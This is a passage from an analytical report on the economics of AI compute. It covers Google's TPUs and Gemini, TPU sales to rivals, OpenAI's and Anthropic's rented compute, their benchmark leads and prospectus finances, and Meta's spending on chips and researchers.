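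Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes that TPUs are cheaper. In April 2026 he invited Google to demonstrate the advantage and added, "It makes no sense in my mind." The best public evidence against his view comes from Citadel Securities, a trading firm that says it runs key workloads on TPUs at 30% lower cost and up to four times as fast. This is one customer's account of workloads it chose itself. The 30% is also based on the price Google charges, so Google's own saving could be larger.

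Owning cheap chips helps less during a shortage. Google could rent out any TPU that it uses for Gemini, so the cost of using it is the rent Google gives up. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, but it has still run short of capacity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had already agreed to rent graphics processors from SpaceX, and in July 2026 it planned to temporarily rent more capacity from other companies, which it expected to put modest pressure on profit margins.

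### Why Google did not lead

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had the chips, the money, the users and many of the researchers. It had also published the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on. Second Thoughts argues that ChatGPT still caught Google "entirely by surprise", and that Google's established products hindered it more than they helped.

Google had not decided to turn its research into a chatbot product, and no surplus of compute or users could make up for that. It may have held back partly because it had more to lose than OpenAI did. A chatbot that answers questions directly might replace searches that carry advertisements, and a wrong answer damages a trusted search engine more than it damages a small company's experiment. Google's first competing chatbot, Bard, gave inconsistent answers and had fewer features than its rivals.

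The threat to advertising has been milder than this reasoning suggests. In October 2026 Pichai reported the fastest growth in search queries in five years and credited AI features, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. But growth in Search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. The additional queries may be worth less to advertisers, but one quarter of data is too little to tell.

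By mid-2026 the main complaint about Google was about coding. Programs that write software with little supervision had become a major source of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic. In an informal survey that Second Thoughts cites, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. The respondents may have leaned towards Anthropic, but evidence from inside Google was similar. Engineers at DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

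In July Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but said its models were at the frontier in other respects. The next Gemini Pro model was months late and senior AI staff had left, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026).

A lack of compute doesn't explain well why Google trails Anthropic. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The ranges overlap, but DeepMind probably had more. Google's distribution couldn't close the gap either, because programmers choose their tools deliberately instead of using whatever comes with their phones.

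### Gemini in autumn 2026

Google recovered quickly. In July it had begun what Pichai called its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. By the end of October it had launched two models from that generation, Argon and Carbon, and Carbon topped one AI index (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). But by mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

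An index is also a poor guide to what most people can use. Google planned to give Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts before releasing it more widely. Argon was available, but with limited capacity.

Google's own figures show steady growth in use:

| Quarter | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Tokens processed per minute for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 650 million | 7 billion |
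| Fourth quarter 2025 | 750 million | 10 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | not given here | 16 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | 950 million | 22 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | 1 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also has around a billion users, so Google has roughly caught up in monthly users. That measure is generous, however, because someone who opens the app once a month counts as much as someone who depends on it. Developers' use is better evidence that people choose Gemini for its quality or price. It rose about four and a half times in a year, though partly because software agents use many more tokens for each task.

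Google's resources allowed it to release a weak chatbot, miss a deadline, lose senior researchers and still fund a larger attempt a few months later. Few companies could survive so many expensive mistakes. Google was able to try again with Gemini, but it has not pulled further ahead with each attempt.

### Who gets the chips inside Google

Alphabet expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its Cloud business in 2026. DeepMind shares the rest with AI features in Search and with the systems that select advertisements and recommend videos. Cloud's and DeepMind's shares aren't fully separate, because some of Cloud's compute runs Gemini for business customers. DeepMind's compute for research, training and running its models came to 1.58 million H100-equivalents, between a third and two fifths of Google's total, depending on whether that total includes chips still awaiting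 installation.

Google can't simply transfer the rest of its compute to DeepMind, because its advertising systems help earn the money that buys the chips. For two years, Google has also been adding Gemini models to its search advertising, with almost one launch a month. The models interpret long, complicated queries that Google previously struggled to match with an advertisement. A better model improves advertising, which pays for compute, which helps build a better model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has this feedback loop on anything like the same scale. Alphabet hasn't published how much revenue the models add, so the loop's strength is hard to judge.

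By July 2026, Cloud customers had contracted for $514 billion of services that Google had yet to deliver. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Pichai told investors Google allocates compute first to frontier models, because they are "the foundation for everything we do", then to Search and YouTube, and then to Cloud. This order is compatible with Cloud's larger share if it applies mainly to new capacity. Still, Google launched Argon without enough compute to meet demand while about half of its machines served the Cloud business.

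### Selling TPUs to rivals

For years Google used TPUs only for its own work. It then rented them out through its cloud, and later smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack began to run them. In May 2026 Google announced that it would sell them directly. In October Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to agree to offer them, starting in 2027. The same month, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy them.

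Anthropic is the largest outside customer. It has signed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and agreed to spend $114.5 billion with Google Cloud. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds these up to roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's compute commitments. That total is an upper estimate of what Anthropic has promised to spend on TPUs, because the Google Cloud contract may include other services and the 2028 to 2031 spending is only a forecast.

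Google is challenging Nvidia, which has a strong hold on the AI chip market. Hindustan Times puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at more than 90%, while *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts its share of total AI chip compute at over 60%. The lower figure includes the chips that Google and Amazon design, and the higher one probably covers mainly chips on open sale. Many programmers know Nvidia's software, CUDA, and would have to adapt their work to leave it. Some smaller cloud companies also fear that Nvidia might cut their supply if they bought from a rival, a punishment nicknamed "Jensen jail". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company is happy for customers to buy only some of its products.

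Nvidia has also helped customers pay. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August 2026 it agreed to provide over $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio that uses only Nvidia's chips. Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030.

Google has copied the method at Lake Mariner in western New York, where a developer is building a data centre full of TPUs to rent to Anthropic. Google has provided a $3.2 billion guarantee, so it has to step in if the rent stops. The guarantee makes the project's debt cheaper, much as Broadcom's support did for Anthropic's TPUs. In return, Google gains a site for its chips without paying for the whole project. It supports similar projects in Louisiana and Texas. It has also made a $5 billion deal with the investment firm Blackstone to create a cloud company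 that will compete with two that Nvidia backs.

A guarantee costs Google little while demand is strong. But if AI developers stopped paying their rent, demand for Google's own cloud would probably be falling too, so Google would take both losses at the same time.

Google also owns part of Anthropic. It has invested $13.3 billion and promised up to $30 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Under the same arrangement, Anthropic has committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity, so some of Google's investment returns as payment for compute. Google's stake of roughly 14% produced about $80 billion of paper profit in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's shareholders gain when Anthropic does well, even if Anthropic does well by taking customers from Gemini.

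### Where the advantage goes

Google can spend the profit from selling a chip on more chips, but the sale also adds to the buyer's computing power. Whether Google's relative advantage grows depends on the profit margin and on what the buyer would otherwise have done.

Epoch AI's estimates, rounded, give DeepMind 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million, a ratio of 1.33. If Google made another 0.4 million, sold them to Anthropic at twice their cost and spent the entire profit on chips for DeepMind, DeepMind would also gain 0.4 million. DeepMind would then have 2 million and Anthropic 1.6 million, so the ratio would fall to 1.25. To keep it at 1.33, Google would have to sell at about 2.3 times cost. In general, the ratio falls unless the profit on each chip, as a multiple of its cost, is at least as large as the existing ratio.

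The result changes if Anthropic could have bought the same capacity from Nvidia or Amazon. Without Google's sale, Anthropic and DeepMind would then each have 1.6 million, and DeepMind would have no lead. Selling would restore the ratio to 1.25 in DeepMind's favor, so refusing to sell would only give the profit to another supplier.

Anthropic's position falls between these cases. It uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so Google can't cut off all of its compute. But it has been short of compute while buying from all three, which suggests that Google's chips add to its total rather than just replacing chips it could have bought elsewhere.

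Google can give up less of its own capacity by selling complete systems, because TPUs in a customer's data centre use the customer's building and electricity and leave Google's sites free for Gemini and Search (Converge Digest, 2026). Google loses little by selling TPUs if power is scarcer than chips, but if chips are scarcer, it gives up compute that DeepMind could have used. Google says that frontier AI gets priority for TPUs. It expected only a small part of its revenue from TPU sales in 2026 and much more in 2027, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), so most of the effect on the balance between Google and its customers is still to come.

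TPUs can benefit even companies that don't buy them, because a credible alternative to Nvidia gives every large buyer more bargaining power. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, Nvidia made a new deal with it, and OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use Google's chips. The timing doesn't prove that the rental led to the deal. OpenAI is also developing its own chip and uses several other suppliers, so Google can't expect to replace Nvidia as the company its rivals depend on.

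Google is gaining ground as a supplier of compute. Its cloud revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the division's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, or from 24% of revenue to 36%. Alphabet named TPU sales as one cause. By July, its cloud business was growing faster than Microsoft's and Amazon's. Gemini shows no comparable sign of pulling away from its rivals. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 2.2 times its 2025 total, while OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending and Anthropic's was growing faster still. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending will go to Google for compute used in models that compete with Gemini.

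## OpenAI and Anthropic: leading on rented computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic started with skilled researchers but without Google's chips, data centres, advertising profits or billions of users, and both still rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT's enormous audience, and Anthropic on a much smaller group of programmers and companies. By late 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, despite OpenAI's large head start in money, compute and users. If these advantages compound, Anthropic should have fallen further behind.

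### OpenAI: users, investors, compute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and released ChatGPT as an experiment. By autumn 2025, more than 800 million people used it every week, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models to revenue, and revenue to more compute, and writes that "the cycle compounds."

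Friar supports this with figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue and its data-centre capacity, measured by the electric power the data centres can draw. Epoch AI converted the power figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Capacity | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million | over $20 billion |

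OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar concludes that compute limited revenue and that more of it would have brought customers in faster. But the figures would be the same if demand came first and OpenAI bought compute to meet it. Revenue per unit of computing power fell, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold while its revenue grew tenfold, which cut revenue per H100-equivalent from $20,000 to about $12,000. Some of the extra compute went into research that may increase revenue later.

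OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. In the spring it had expected revenue of just over $12 billion for the whole year, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Investors made up the difference. By December OpenAI had raised $58 billion, about twice as much as Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Many of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, but the size of the audience helped persuade investors that revenue would follow. OpenAI's loop therefore depended as much on investors' confidence as on its sales.

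### Anthropic: programmers, revenue, compute

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Consumers mostly ignored it, and in May 2025 Claude's consumer chatbot had 2% of ChatGPT's traffic.

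Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, and Claude Code, a programming tool launched that year, was already earning almost $1 billion a year. Programming suited a company with few users because, according to Second Thoughts, an engineer running several AI agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Many of these customers also pay by the token. In late 2025 Anthropic had about 20 million users, a fortieth of OpenAI's total, but its annualised revenue was nearly half of OpenAI's.

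Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. It reached an annualised $9 billion by the end of 2025 and $30 billion three months later. Its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, and to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

### Why cloud companies financed both

A cloud company that invests in a developer gets part of its money back through sales of compute, as Google does with Anthropic, and keeps the shares. It also gets a leading model to resell to its business customers. Microsoft put $13.75 billion into OpenAI and held 27% of it in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and built it a network of data centres, Project Rainier, that runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Its Indiana campus had computing power equivalent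 to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Amazon, like Google with its TPUs, can also use a large developer's business to prove that customers can manage without Nvidia.

The shares have also been valuable, at least on paper. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake, more than it had invested. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the same quarter. The difference is weak evidence of which developer was doing better, because Amazon revalued its stake after a funding round while Microsoft recorded a share of OpenAI's losses.

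Competition authorities worried that these deals would give the cloud companies power over AI development. In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could reduce other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the two developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control, that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's deal to qualify.

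Anthropic has since described some of the same risks in its prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for compute first and learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). So far, though, the cloud companies have competed for both developers' business rather than holding them back. OpenAI relied on a single compute provider three years ago and now uses many, including Amazon and Google. Anthropic spent years on software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Changing suppliers was expensive, as the American staff had expected, but both companies were growing fast enough to afford it.

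### The smaller company catches up

At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about 70% of OpenAI's, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites. A rival's estimate deserves some caution, but Anthropic's cloud bill, which was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, suggests an even wider gap.

Anthropic's revenue was still catching up with OpenAI's. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold in 2025, which implies that it was about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, or 15% of OpenAI's. It had reached about 45% of OpenAI's a year later, and was larger than OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026.

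Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in sales before its spending on compute approached OpenAI's, which suggests that compute did not determine revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 80% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI would spend in 2026.

Second Thoughts attributes the change largely to focus. OpenAI pursued video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, while Anthropic worked on coding. Focus fits the timing better than any explanation based on resources, since OpenAI had more of nearly every resource. But this explanation relies on hindsight, and OpenAI's side projects might have looked wise if one had succeeded.

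Compute still matters. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had more of it than all but a few companies. A developer seems to need compute on roughly that scale to compete at the frontier, but the one with the most doesn't automatically win. Second Thoughts argues that early success brought OpenAI and Anthropic investment, customers and talent, and that others will find it very hard to catch them. This loop can keep both companies ahead of the rest without favouring either.

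### Who had the best model

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below groups the models that set a new high score on this index by developer, and dates each lead from the release of the model that took it. Since the Epoch data stop in August 2026, the last two rows use the Artificial Analysis index, which calculates its scores differently.

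| Leading developer | Models | Took the lead | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 29 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
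| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | at least 8 weeks |
| Google (Artificial Analysis) | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | a few weeks at most |
| Anthropic (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | first on 17 November |

The Decoder counts 17 changes of lead after February 2024 and finds that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. In eight of those changes, however, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. From GPT-4's release until June 2026, OpenAI led 86% of the time. Its advantages may well have helped it regain the lead so often.

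OpenAI's advantages didn't help it widen its lead, as they would have if they had compounded. In July 2023, GPT-4 was nearly 7 points ahead of Anthropic's new Claude 2. The best models were then improving by about 6 points a year, so Anthropic was roughly a year behind. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro was 2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. By then the best models were gaining 14 points a year, so OpenAI led its nearest rival by about seven weeks.

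The closest leads are also too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. In another Epoch AI dataset with slightly different scores, GPT-5.5 Pro is still just ahead.

The index also doesn't measure everything customers pay for. In December 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5 points behind OpenAI's, a gap of more than four months at the rate models were then improving. Yet Second Thoughts describes near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, above all coding. A company can evidently win the most profitable market without having the best model overall.

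### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Companies must file a prospectus with detailed accounts, the S-1, before they can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic published its S-1 in October 2026 and updated it twice in November. The filing is the best public evidence on whether a frontier developer's revenue can pay for its compute.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
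|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Early in 2025 Anthropic earned only 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, so revenue could not have funded its growth. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice the compute bill. At least part of the improvement came from timing, because Anthropic had ordered most of the capacity long before demand jumped, and revenue then rose much faster than costs. Later it had to pay more to catch up. In the third quarter it used an extra $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which lowered its revenue per dollar of compute, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue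 jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. At least 66%, or $5.9 billion, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and free public access made up the rest. Anthropic can therefore make a large profit on each answer it sells and still lose money overall if it spends enough on the next model.

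By June 2026, Anthropic had used up only about $9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The share sale in November and the private placements alongside it brought in more than $107 billion, including almost $2 billion for shares that the founders sold. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies expected to buy shares in the private placements, so Anthropic's suppliers were again financing it.

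Anthropic's third quarter was weaker. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mainly from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rises, the notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

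According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in commitments in its filing of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Mint reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without fixed amounts. Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace comes to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so Anthropic has to grow a good deal more to pay for what it has already ordered.

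### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI has promised more than Anthropic but earns less. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports its third-quarter loss.

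| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Compute commitments to the end of 2030 | $452 billion, including some other items | about $750 billion |
| Reserves | $132 billion (June) | over $130 billion (September) |

Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost, while OpenAI leaves out its partners' share. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the $70 billion figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulating in September included partners' sales in full. That made it 40% higher than the figure under OpenAI's own method. If OpenAI's revenue for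 the whole third quarter were raised by the same 40%, it would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to roughly 20%. OpenAI's loss would not change, since the extra revenue would go to the partners.

OpenAI's sales depended heavily on its latest model. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled around the time GPT-6.2 received a cooler reception. Its distribution did little to protect it from that slowdown. By July its models reached more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), but advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in only $3 billion a year when sales growth stopped. The advertising business is less than a year old and may still become large.

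Investors had become more cautious by then. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Raising capital is the weakest point in the loop for OpenAI because it loses about as much as it earns.

### How long they can outgrow the world

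OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t

If the two companies' share of all AI compute grew by a third each year, it would reach 27% after one year, 36% after two and 84% after five. It would double in about 2.4 years. After 5.6 years, the companies would need more compute than exists.

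The growth has to slow before that. Google, Meta and others own much of the world's compute and need it for their own products, so the last part of the total would be very expensive to obtain. Once the two companies can no longer increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, even though chips keep delivering more computing per dollar. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

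Progress would continue if spending levelled off, because each year's new chips would still add to the existing stock and researchers would find better ways to use them. But the two companies would compete more directly. In the calculation, both quadruple their compute, so they gain on everyone else but not on each other. Once there is no room for both to keep doing that, each can grow faster only by outbidding the other, and the owners of chips and power can charge them more.

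### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Customers who pay by use provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this with Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which stood at $265.6 billion at the end of June, about 25 times its $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but from early 2027 it can end its rental of xAI's chips on 90 days' notice.

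Fixed costs magnify the effect of any change in demand on profit. When revenue doubled in the spring, most of the increase was left over after paying for compute. But if Anthropic's revenue fell by a fifth from the third quarter's pace, to about $54 billion a year, it would be $16 billion short of the coming year's commitments, even before paying salaries. Its reserves could cover the shortfall for some time, but that would leave less money for new research.

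Revenue can fall even if customers stay. In September Anthropic released a model that cut the cost of a task by about 40%, partly through a lower price, so a customer has to run about two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80%, so customers have to use it five times as much to spend the same amount. So far, demand has grown fast enough to make up for cuts like these.

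Some customers do switch quickly. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to a Wall Street Journal chart relayed in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Because switching is so easy there, these swings exaggerate what happens elsewhere. OpenAI's total revenue levelled off rather than falling, but a company that has planned for rapid growth can get into trouble even if it keeps all its customers.

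Amodei has said that ordering too little compute sends customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He says the company plans around a low-growth forecast that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. OpenAI was bolder, and judgements of its strategy have changed with demand. In spring 2026, when compute was scarce, Second Thoughts said that OpenAI's early data-centre deals might give it an important advantage. By December, OpenAI's investors were worrying about how it would pay for them.

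### Selling AI or building it

A successful developer also has to choose between using its chips to serve its current model and using them to train the next one. Benn Stancil, in *Leaderbored*, argues that this choice keeps the lead passing from one company to another. A company builds the best model, customers rush to use it, and the company moves chips from research to serving them. A rival with fewer customers keeps its chips on research, builds a better model and takes the customers, and then faces the same choice.

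Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers, while its rival has 80 and uses 20. The leader has 70 units left for research and the rival 60. If demand for the leader's model doubles and demand for the rival's halves, the leader has 40 units left and the rival 70. The leader still has more compute in total, but its rival can now do far more research. Stancil acknowledges that real companies can't move chips around so freely and that good models also depend on researchers and data.

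Events up to April 2026 fit this account. Anthropic was struggling to find enough compute for Claude's new customers while OpenAI was training GPT-5.5, which drew many programmers back. Anthropic's service kept failing, and its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, according to Second Thoughts.

However, Anthropic's accounts don't show research losing out. In the first half of 2026, when its sales were growing fastest, its spending on training, research and internal use was about five times what it had been a year earlier, and made up a larger share of its compute bill. When demand exceeded what it could supply, it seems to have protected research and turned sales away, so the shortage reduced its customers and revenue rather than holding back its next model. It took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June, less than two months after GPT-5.5.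 The trade-off Stancil describes is real, but a leader can choose whether to give up research or sales, and with enough cash it can rent enough computing power to end the shortage within a few months.

Stancil also thinks that computers are the only lasting advantage in AI, because models become alike and employees change jobs. This is a better argument for owning compute than for renting it, because when a lease ends, the chips and the power connection stay with the owner, who can offer them to a rival. Anthropic has begun to move in this direction with Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the sites and power and run data centres for it. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects this to make it less dependent on the cloud companies it competes with. The programme gives Anthropic more control over its compute, but it will still lease the equipment for five years at a time,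 which adds to the payments it can't avoid.

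## Meta and xAI: money and chips without the leading model

OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can lead on rented chips. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Elon Musk's xAI both built computing power on a scale that few companies can afford, and both reach users through their own apps. Yet only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top score on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4's release and August 2026, which suggests that compute and capital are not enough to produce the leading model.

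### What Meta's chips are for

At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That was more than OpenAI rented. But many of Meta's chips run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads each person sees. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half the compute went to these systems and half to frontier AI. At that split, Meta would have had 1.15 million H100-equivalents for frontier AI at the end of the year, about what Anthropic had and well below OpenAI's 1.7 million. The share for frontier AI has probably risen since, because Meta prioritized that work in late 2025. Meta also began renting capacity from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

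Meta has good reason to keep using chips for advertising. It says its advertising models and AI-based understanding of users contributed to an 8.3% rise in clicks on Facebook advertisements and a 15.7% rise in conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like), according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. An early Instagram trial that used language models to work out what people like raised one type of conversion by only 1%. Like Google, Meta can spend the revenue from better advertising on more chips, but this evidence suggests that language models contribute little to the improvement, so Meta could grow richer for years even if its chatbots lagged.

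Early in 2026 Meta (2026) planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and by October Meta (2026) expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in. That quarter's spending was about three and a half times Anthropic's compute bill, though Meta's figure includes buildings and equipment that will last for years.

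### Meta buys a laboratory

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Meta's models that year "fell flat in Silicon Valley", according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that two versions of Llama 4 scored 18 and 13 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Meta's next model scored 52 a year later.

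Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to leading researchers and promised the unit "industry-leading levels of compute". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025) describes pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars across the industry, and seemingly billions for a few people. Meta told investors that pay, particularly for AI staff, would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

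The new unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods for training models. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and trailed only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta did not release the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that the new methods matched Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace a company would need about two years to increase its compute tenfold. Better methods therefore did more for Meta in those nine months than any chips it could plausibly have bought. But Second Thoughts estimates that the major American labs usually reduce the compute they need by just as much each year, so Meta may only have regained ground it had lost.

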